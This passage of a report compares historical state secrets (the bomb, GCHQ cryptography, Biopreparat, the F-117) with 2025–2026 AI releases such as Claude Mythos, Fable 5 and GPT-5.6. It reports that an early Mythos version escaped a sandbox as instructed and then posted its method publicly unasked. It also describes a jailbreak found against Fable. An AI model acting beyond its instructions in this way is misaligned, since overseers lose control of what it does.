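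In April 1950, partly in response to the Soviet bomb, American officials produced NSC 68, a secret policy paper that called for the massive military spending Stalin had hoped to avoid. It is hard to blame Truman's announcement for this, because the officials who wrote the paper would have known about the test anyway. Having the bomb also made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South, and who had announced it hardly mattered.

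### Public-key cryptography

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, developed public-key cryptography in secret. It lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, which older ciphers require and somebody has to deliver safely. James Ellis of GCHQ suggested in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

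Williamson's method is simple enough to follow with small numbers. Suppose that Ann and Bob openly agree to use 2 and 13.

1. Ann secretly picks 5. She calculates 2⁵, which is 32, divides it by 13 and sends Bob the remainder, 6.
2. Bob secretly picks 4. He calculates 2⁴, which is 16, and sends Ann the remainder, 3.
3. Ann raises Bob's 3 to the power of 5 and gets 243. Bob raises Ann's 6 to the power of 4 and gets 1,296. Divided by 13, both numbers leave 9, which is now their shared key.

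An eavesdropper has seen 2, 13, 6 and 3, but neither secret power. She could try every possibility with numbers this small, but that would take an ordinary computer far too long if the numbers had hundreds of digits.

An idea that fits into three steps is hard to keep secret even if nobody leaks it, because others can discover it independently. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in California published essentially the same method as one GCHQ had kept secret. The following year three researchers at MIT found the method Cocks had discovered at GCHQ, and it became famous under their initials, RSA. GCHQ's secrecy had given it a lead of two to six years, depending on which discoveries one compares.

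GCHQ kept quiet about having been first for another two decades, making the facts public only in 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) records that Ellis died on 25 November that year and that Cocks gave a public lecture on their work on 18 December. GCHQ also began to release six papers dating from 1970 to 1987, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. The disclosure settled who had been first but changed little else, because the technique was already in use worldwide.

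Secrecy may have limited what GCHQ gained from the discovery, in a way it could not see at the time. When Diffie asked Ellis about it, Ellis replied that "you people made much more of it than we did." The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie* credits the public version with creating a new field and the basis of most everyday internet security. Outsiders could test the idea, improve it and find uses that a spy agency had no need to think of. GCHQ might have found more uses itself if more of its staff had known, but nobody can check that now.

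Secrecy did help insiders. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* says that Ellis was inspired by an earlier idea in which the recipient of a message does all the work of hiding it. The US government had classified that idea, so university researchers could not build on it as Ellis did.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It then greatly expanded its programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a research organisation with a civilian cover story. *Vladimir Pasechnik*, Wright's (2001) obituary of a Biopreparat scientist, describes a network of secret laboratories with several thousand scientists and technicians. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, says in his memoir *Biohazard* that the country stockpiled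 hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

The treaty had no inspectors, so the countries that complied had no way to check whether others did. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviets could therefore point to their promise under the treaty while breaking it.

The first strong sign of cheating was an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological weapons facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The National Security Archive recounts that reports reached the West that October. The American and Soviet governments argued about the cause throughout the 1980s.

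The American charge was correct, but the United States couldn't prove it. As late as September 1988, FAS's *Anthrax Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* called the evidence for American claims about Soviet germ and toxin weapons "largely discredited" and accused the government of repeating them every year without confronting the evidence. FAS had some reason to be sceptical, since the government's claim that "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia was a toxin weapon has not held up well. Outsiders who can't inspect anything have to judge an accusation largely by the accuser's reputation.

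In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow, whose leaders debated what to do and rebuffed the complaints, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). The Western public heard little of this. Pasechnik's name first appeared in the British press in January 1993, in The Spectator (1993). By then the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that Sverdlovsk was connected to weapons research and, in April 1992, ordered an end to work on offensive biological weapons. According to a later history quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*, officials did not obey the order.

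For most of this period, the secret depended on thousands of people in a police state keeping quiet. One of them, Pasechnik, revealed it to a government when he got the chance to travel abroad. That government shared it with almost nobody, so the public waited more than two years longer to find out. The British and Americans may have hoped that private pressure would work better than a public accusation. If so, it had achieved little by the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

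### The F-117

The Pentagon revealed its stealth aircraft in stages. In December 1978 it decided to develop a full-scale stealth attack aircraft, the F-117. In 1980 it briefly admitted that it was testing planes that were hard to detect by radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* dates the F-117's first flight to June 1981. The Pentagon acknowledged the plane in November 1988 and showed it to the public in April 1990.

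The F-117 was hard to hide completely. In July 1986 one crashed near Bakersfield, California, and The National Interest's *F-117 Nighthawk* reports that press speculation then became intense. A toy company had sold a model kit of the supposed stealth fighter, which looked little like the real one. The public therefore knew that such a plane existed and roughly what it was for, but was wrong about its shape.

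Hiding even that much about the F-117 was expensive and limited when pilots could fly. The Air Force spent more than $295 million turning a run-down airstrip at Tonopah, Nevada, into a modern base with 54 single-aircraft hangars and extraordinary security, according to All-Aero's *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk* (2025), though it would have spent some of that on a base anyway. Pilots flew only at night to avoid being seen. The F-117 had one seat, so a new pilot had to make his first flight in it alone and in the dark. Daytime flights could begin once the Pentagon had admitted that the plane existed and released a single, deliberately misleading photograph.

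The F-117 remained useful after the Pentagon acknowledged it. It had its greatest success in the Gulf War of 1991, more than two years after the acknowledgement and almost a year after the public could first see the plane at an air base. An enemy who knew the plane existed still had to find it on radar, so the Air Force could disclose its existence while keeping the details of its design secret. METR and Kokotajlo want AI companies to do much the same with their models. The Air Force might have disclosed the plane years earlier without losing much, although an enemy with more warning would also have had more time to improve its radar.

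### Who stayed in the dark longest

| Programme | Who was involved | How long the secret held | How outsiders found out | What followed disclosure | What secrecy cost or saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 485,000 workers, few of whom knew the purpose | About three years from the American public | Soviet spies; the public from Truman | Astonishment at home and a faster Soviet programme | Surprise against Japan, but almost no oversight |
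| Soviet bomb | Unknown | Five days after the test before the first trace | Air and rain samples | Part of the reason for a US military build-up | Misled US analysts by nearly four years |
| Public-key cryptography | Unknown | Two to six years for the idea, 27 for who had it first | Outsiders found it for themselves | Credit for GCHQ's staff | A short lead that GCHQ hardly used |
| Biopreparat | Several thousand staff | About 15 years | An accident, then a defector | Protests, then a Russian order to stop | A long breach of the treaty and false explanations for at least 68 deaths |
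| F-117 | Unknown | Almost ten years from the decision to build it | A crash and rumours, then the Pentagon | Daytime flying | A costly base and riskier training |

In several of these cases, a government's main foreign rival learned its secret before its own public did. The Soviet government knew about the Manhattan Project years before the American public. It also learned how the United States had detected the Soviet bomb while the American public could still only guess. Western intelligence had Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat in 1989, but Russia didn't publicly admit to the programme until 1992. This is partly because foreign governments put more effort into finding out than most citizens, who rely on the news. They employ spies, fly planes with air filters and interview defectors.

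This pattern has exceptions. The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked if Germany is counted as the main rival in 1944, and the Soviets hid their bomb's progress from American analysts until it went off. There is no good evidence of what Moscow knew about GCHQ's discovery or when it learned what the F-117 could do, so neither case counts for or against the pattern. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a government can't assume a programme hidden from its legislature is also hidden from its rivals. If rivals know about the programme, citizens suffer the harms of secrecy and get little protection from it.

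This matters most for Aschenbrenner's proposal for a closely guarded state project. The Manhattan Project had far tighter security than today's AI companies, and its staff wrongly believed the security had worked.

### What the comparison with AI leaves out

Famous secrets are a poor sample of all secrets. People write books about a hidden programme if it produced something important and later came to light. They rarely write about one that leaked in its first month or never built anything, and they can't write about one that is still secret. Including the early leaks would make secrecy look more fragile, while including the surviving secrets would make it look more durable. Nobody knows how many there are of each, so the average of these five cases is a bad guide to how long an AI company could keep a model hidden.

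The Manhattan Project employed nearly half a million people without the public working out its purpose. One case is enough to show that such secrecy is possible, so an AI company with a few thousand employees would not necessarily leak.

Governments have tools for keeping secrets that companies lack. They can censor newspapers in wartime, hide spending in a budget and imprison people for talking. A company can make its researchers sign confidentiality agreements, but it can't stop them from moving to a competitor. It also has to raise money, and most companies need customers, who have to know that a product exists. A company could sell a weaker model and hide a stronger one, but it would have to keep persuading investors that their money was being put to good use. SSI has so far persuaded investors by showing its research to a few of them.

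A company may also find it harder to keep the secret from its staff. Construction workers at Oak Ridge could do their jobs without knowing what the plant was for, but an engineer who writes code with an unreleased model every day soon has a fair idea of how good it is. The company could restrict the model to a small team, as Kokotajlo expects, but then most of its staff would lose the help that makes the model so valuable.

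On the other hand, companies are easier to hold to account after an accident than governments. An accident at a secret Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk killed people outside its walls, and the government lied about it for 13 years. OpenAI soon admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and state officials demanded documents, which lawyers could not demand from the Soviet army. Hugging Face was also able to publish its own account, unlike the families in Sverdlovsk.

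AI development also leaves different physical evidence from a nuclear programme. A nuclear programme needs mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and inspectors can measure how much uranium goes into and out of them. A bomb test spreads dust across an ocean. A large AI training run needs a data centre, which outsiders can see, but they can't tell from it what the model has learned. Even with nuclear weapons, the analysts who trusted their estimates of the scarcest ingredient were wrong by nearly four years. Someone who judges an AI company by its chips could make the same mistake, particularly when better methods let the company do more with the same computing power. It might be better to look for clues like the calcium from Bitterfeld, such as a purchase, a change in staff behaviour or a sudden silence that makes little sense if progress is slow.

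Flyorov's method would be harder to use today. In 1942 he noticed that a whole subject had vanished from the journals, which was unusual. AI companies already keep many of their techniques secret, so one more missing paper reveals little. If a company has published very little from the start, there is no drop in publications to notice.

The largest difference is how easily a rival can copy the result. Espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, by Burr's account, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Their first test came four years after Hiroshima. A thief who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough suitable chips, and could perhaps run the model the same day. A thief who steals a training method still has to train a model, so this is more like stealing the design of a bomb. A rival may not need to steal anything if the idea can be stated briefly and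 other people are working on the same problem, as GCHQ discovered.

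## How governments, markets and professions reacted to sudden AI announcements

On six occasions between January 2025 and December 2026, investors, officials and researchers had to respond quickly to AI systems or results that seemed to arrive all at once. In the first case, unlike the others, most of the information had already been public for weeks. AI companies usually hide a model for weeks or months, and outsiders react within days of hearing about it. There has been less time to study these reactions than the effects of technologies that governments kept secret for years in the last century, which historians have had decades to examine.

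### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. DeepSeek reported scores in mathematics and coding close to those of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and let anyone download R1's weights. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any American company had ever lost in a day. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could build such a good model cheaply, AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

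Very little of this was new on 27 January. DeepSeek had opened a preview of R1 to the public on 20 November 2024, and on 26 December it released V3, the model it used to build R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put V3's training at 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also published a paper with R1. Investors then had four trading days to react, yet Nvidia's shares closed higher on 24 January than they had before R1's release.

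Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and the story was suddenly all over the news. An investor who had read the technical report in December had little reason to sell while everyone else was ignoring it. By Monday, investors knew that other investors had heard the story too. On Tuesday the shares rose by almost 9%, recovering less than half of the loss, although nobody had learned much more about DeepSeek's methods overnight.

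Officials noticed at about the same time as investors. President Trump called DeepSeek's progress a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy's data protection authority soon blocked the app because of how DeepSeek handled personal data rather than how capable the model was.

R1 was better at reasoning than V3, so investors were reacting partly to something new. But the cost figure that alarmed them had already been public for a month. This is a problem for proposals that companies give warning by publishing test results, because publication only helps if somebody reads the results, understands them and can persuade others to take them seriously.

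### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public knew nothing about it. Anthropic's best released model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out earlier that month.

The secret lasted 30 days and ended by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search for them. The company's blog software made uploaded files public by default. One file, a draft announcement of Mythos, described the model as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity and set out a plan to give it to defenders early. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing its most capable model yet with a few customers.

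*Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (Singh and Dastin, 2026) reports that shares in cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell sharply after the leak. Investors had ignored DeepSeek's detailed cost figures for a month, but they reacted to a draft blog post about a model they couldn't try. They may have sold too hastily. Twelve days later Anthropic named both companies as partners in its effort to fix security flaws in the world's software, which suggests it still expected to need them.

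Anthropic announced this effort in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April. Eleven named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software would use Mythos for defensive security work. Many of the partners had already had the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and a public report on its findings within 90 days.

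Mythos had by then found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic described flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a longer description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the same text in April. Until then, outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

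### How large the jump was

The announcement revealed a lot at once, but the underlying progress may have been more gradual. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos lets readers compare the model with those the public could already use. In the table, the rival is whichever of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best rival | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
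| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 53.4% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) | 77.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 44.4% (Gemini) | 56.8% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) | 79.6% |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad proofs) | 42.3% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.3% | 94.3% (Gemini) | 94.5% |

Anthropic's score in olympiad mathematics rose from 42.3% to 97.6%, but the new score was only 2.4 points above OpenAI's. In repairing software, Anthropic's lead over the best rival was about 20 points. For people who followed the whole field, the surprise was therefore much smaller and concentrated in software. On the science test, every model in the table scored near the maximum, where a large difference in ability might hardly show.

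Anthropic also combined hundreds of tests into one capability score for each model and fitted straight lines to the scores over time. It estimated that progress in the period leading to Mythos was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the second line began. That range is wide, and few of the tests were hard enough to measure Mythos precisely. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers and gave outside reviewers more detail about them than it gave the public.

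The model surprised its developer in some ways. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, but in later testing an early version that had been told to break out of a sandbox and contact a researcher did so, and then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them, so even if it had told regulators everything it knew on 24 February, they would have learned too little about this danger.

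METR, Epoch AI and government testers examined the model before the announcement. Anthropic could also have told the banks, most software companies and the public something about it in March. The leak shows that a short description was already more or less written.

### The banks and the finance ministers

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting to make sure the banks understood the risk from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, but his bank was the only one named as a Glasswing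 partner, and so the only one publicly known to have access to Mythos.

A warning without the tool still has some value. A bank can install updates faster, disconnect old systems and prepare for an attack. But it can't fix a flaw in somebody else's operating system, or even find out whether the flaw exists.

In Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, Ovais Rehman Shah, a law student at Cornell, notes that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, and argues that this leaves the banks legally exposed. Directors of an American company can be personally liable if they ignore a serious warning, and listed companies must tell investors about material cybersecurity risks. If one of the banks suffers an attack, a court may have to decide whether its board ignored a warning that nobody wrote down. Shah wants the regulators to send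 each bank a confidential summary after such a meeting, which the bank would have to pass to its board's risk committee. That seems an improvement with little downside, since a confidential summary would protect the details of a threat as well as an unrecorded meeting does.

Officials in other countries hurried to catch up. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England reportedly planned a similar meeting. War in the Middle East and an energy shock dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington, but Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that Mythos "added a layer of dread" and that policymakers had far more questions than answers. All eleven named partners were based in the United States, so a finance minister from another country might well have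 known of no company at home that had used the model.

It was unclear who had decided to hold Mythos back. Anthropic presented this as its own decision and wrote that its safety policy had not required it. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out". Both accounts could be true. But to estimate how long it had to prepare, a bank would have needed to know who would choose the release date and on what grounds.

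### How well the limited release worked

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos on the day its limited release was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group kept using Mythos for at least two weeks, apparently not for cyberattacks, and so probably spent more time with it than most of the officials who were worried about it. Anthropic said it was investigating.

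Others also caught up with Anthropic sooner than it might have hoped. Within weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the UK AI Security Institute considered it the world's most capable model on individual cybersecurity tasks, and that it appeared similar to Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a whole attack. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop customers from using it for cyberattacks.

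By 2 June, the partners had used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. The partners' discoveries are the strongest evidence in any of the six episodes that early access helps. The evidence would be stronger with a count of how many flaws the partners had repaired and how many users had installed the repairs, because an unrepaired flaw is still dangerous. Nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found without Mythos.

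### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave its partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier (nine weeks), the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this strong.

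This time the US government had plenty of notice. It had known about the earlier Mythos model for at least two months. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in the weeks before Fable's launch trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

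Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic under export control law to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and among its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government gave no details of its concern in the order.

The concern turned out to come from Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding, because three less capable models that were already available, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested,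 even its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order removed a model for something attackers could still do with many others. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, so it is not a neutral judge, but other people could repeat the comparison with the public models.

Outside experts disagreed about the motive. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball could not tell whether the government was punishing Anthropic or had simply become extremely hawkish, and called the order "cartoonish" either way. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February over military uses of its models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition in every press release. His argument has some merit, because when a company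 tells officials that a model is too dangerous to release and then releases a version of it, they will naturally worry that the safeguards might fail.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive had resisted. So the order may have been less sudden for the negotiators than for customers, who had no warning. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were affected, and a business in Berlin or São Paulo that had rebuilt its work around Fable that week lost access to it in an evening. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European AI.

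On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

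### GPT-5.6's restricted preview

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. After OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, the government asked it to limit the initial release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced that only a few trusted partners, whose identities OpenAI had shared with the government, would get the models at first. OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including defenders, and should not become the long-term default. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did further tests. *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week* reported that the Commerce Department then approved the public launch, which took place on 9 July.

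The two interventions are worth comparing because the same government made both in the same month, over similar worries about cyberattacks. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 caused much less disruption, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had begun to depend on the model. Losing a model already in use is more disruptive than waiting for a new one. OpenAI also benefited from going second, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic and officials had two more weeks of practice.

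Neither intervention covered how the companies used stronger models internally. The government spent weeks deciding whether customers could have GPT-5.6. The day after its public launch, the Hugging Face break-in began, in which a stronger, unreleased OpenAI prototype did most of the damage.

### Results from models nobody else could use

In autumn 2026 AI companies began publishing large numbers of research results from models that outsiders could not use. Outside researchers could often check a result completely because many of the proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. But they could not ask the model another question, find out how often it failed or estimate what it would solve next.

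The clearest example of a sudden change was OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a long list of conditions, each offering at most three ways to satisfy it. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of choices, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. The refutation removed the basis for those arguments in a day. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also published a refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. At least one company therefore had the answer to a central question in the field for ten days while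 researchers elsewhere kept writing papers that assumed the opposite.

Many young mathematicians were already pessimistic about their careers before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, almost all of whom answered before that release. About 70% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Several famous problems had been solved since May, and this seems to have been enough to discourage them. Worried people may also have been more likely to answer.

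This suggests that gradual disclosure doesn't necessarily make a change easy to bear. The students saw public precursors for months, and many could use strong public models themselves, but they had no sensible way to act on the information. A doctoral student in her fourth year can't easily switch fields, and she doesn't know whether universities will want more mathematicians in five years or far fewer. More notice would have helped her mainly if it had come before she started the degree.

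Institutions had more options than students. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The last two conferences received about 800 submissions each, but STOC's public list for 2027 reached 1,665 in November. The rules were not enough to keep numbers down, although there might have been even more papers without them.

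The video is a clever requirement because it makes people show that they understand their proof, which AI had not made easy. A committee can no longer assume that understanding from a correct proof. A group of theory faculty applied the same reasoning to hiring. According to Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), they urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The people who wrote these reforms didn't need access to the companies' internal models, because they could see how the models were affecting their field.

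### Lattice cryptography

The calmest response came in cryptography, where a surprise can do the most immediate damage. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of certain problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting it because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, but the fourth describes a new attack.

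The attack is an algorithm for quantum computers that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Such an algorithm is much slower than a practical one on large problems but far faster than an exponential one. As a rough illustration, take a problem of size 1,024:

- A polynomial algorithm that needs *n*³ steps would take about 10⁹ of them.
- A quasi-polynomial algorithm that needs *n* to the power of log₂ *n* steps would take about 10³⁰.
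- An exponential algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰⁸.

These formulas show only how differently the three kinds grow, and the number of steps in Anthropic's algorithm follows a different formula. So a headline calling the attack a breakthrough and a cryptographer saying that nobody's messages are at risk could both be right.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published its opinion almost at once. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to keep adopting the new encryption. The papers came out on 30 November and the assessment is dated the same month, so the panel had probably seen the results beforehand. On 3 December NIST, the agency responsible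 for the standards, announced that it had also assessed the results and remained confident.

In the same week, US officials urged organisations to switch to the new encryption faster because of other, unpublished discoveries that affect cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The officials may well have been right to keep the details quiet until people could protect themselves. But a hospital's IT manager, who could read the panel's reasons for staying calm about lattices, had only the government's word for how worried to be about the unpublished discoveries.

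### Whether notice, access or preparation made the difference

| Episode | What outsiders could have known beforehand | Who could use the system early | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | A preview for two months and V3's training cost for one | Everyone, for a week before the crash | Nvidia lost 17% in a day |
| Mythos Preview | Leaked plans for 12 days | Glasswing partners and some official testers | Share falls after the leak, then a private warning to banks |
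| Fable 5 | Mythos's test results for nine weeks | US and British government testers, among others | The government had it withdrawn after three days |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5, already on public release | Trusted partners, for 13 days | The government delayed its launch |
| AI results in mathematics and computing | A series of AI proofs since May | Mostly the companies' own staff | Pessimism among the young, new conference rules |
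| Lattice attack | The steady run of earlier AI results | Probably a panel of cryptographers, who saw the papers but may not have used the model | Quick and public reassurance |

Advance notice alone explains little about these reactions. Investors had weeks of notice before the DeepSeek crash and didn't act on it. The government had months of notice before Fable and still acted within hours of deciding there was a problem. Only in the Mythos case did many people have too little notice, and even then they wanted to know what they should do.

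Access did more good than announcements alone, at least for defenders, because it let the Glasswing partners find thousands of flaws. It also let an outside user find the jailbreak that led to the Fable order. Early testers are meant to find jailbreaks, but this one caused trouble because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with widely available tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. If the two sides had agreed on such a scale in May, officials might have asked for a repair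 and left the model running. They could still have disagreed about the score, but they would at least have been arguing about evidence.

Preparation seems to best explain the calm in cryptography. The field had public standards, an agency responsible for them, a migration already under way and experts who could judge within a day or so whether an attack mattered. The banks had none of this for AI models in April. Their regulators improvised a meeting, where attendees received a warning but no instructions.

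A simpler explanation for the calm reaction, though, is that the lattice attack did not break the standards. Preparation helped people find out how serious the attack was. If it had broken the standards, a well-prepared panel would have said so just as quickly, and the reaction would have been far from calm.

### What six episodes cannot settle

The earlier episodes influenced the later ones, so they can't be treated as independent tests of how people react to sudden announcements. Officials who dealt with Fable in June 2026 remembered Mythos, and OpenAI planned GPT-5.6's launch knowing that Fable had been suspended. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may also have mattered more to the Fable order than how the company announced its models, and there is no way to know whether the order would have come if the relationship had been better.

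There is no sensible way to rank harms as different as a fall in a share price, a withdrawn model and a discouraged student. Some of the reactions may also have been correct. Nvidia's investors overreacted if demand for chips was always going to grow, but the bank regulators may have been right to be as alarmed as they were.

These are also the episodes that people noticed. Most flagship launches in the first half of 2026 moved no markets and prompted no emergency meetings. Some may have been just as surprising to the few people who looked closely. If so, people usually ignore a jump in AI capability, and a study of only the famous cases would not show this.

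The biggest limit of this comparison is that these announcements were smaller surprises than the one it is meant to prepare for. Before each announcement, the public could already use strong models, and rivals often matched the new system within weeks. Mythos stayed completely secret for 30 days, and the leak still drove shares down before anyone outside had seen a test result. Kokotajlo expected companies to stay silent for much longer, especially once they had AGI. We can't infer from the events of 2025 and 2026 how a government would behave if it suddenly learned of a system a year ahead of anything it had seen.

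## Whether announcing progress makes rivals race harder

People who would withhold news of AI progress and people who would disclose it disagree most about how rivals would react. Secrecy may be justified if an announcement would lead other companies or countries to drop their safety work and hurry. But if rivals are already going as fast as they can, secrecy achieves very little and leaves the public without a warning. Game theorists have modelled the question, and the Cold War and recent AI releases provide some evidence.

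### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

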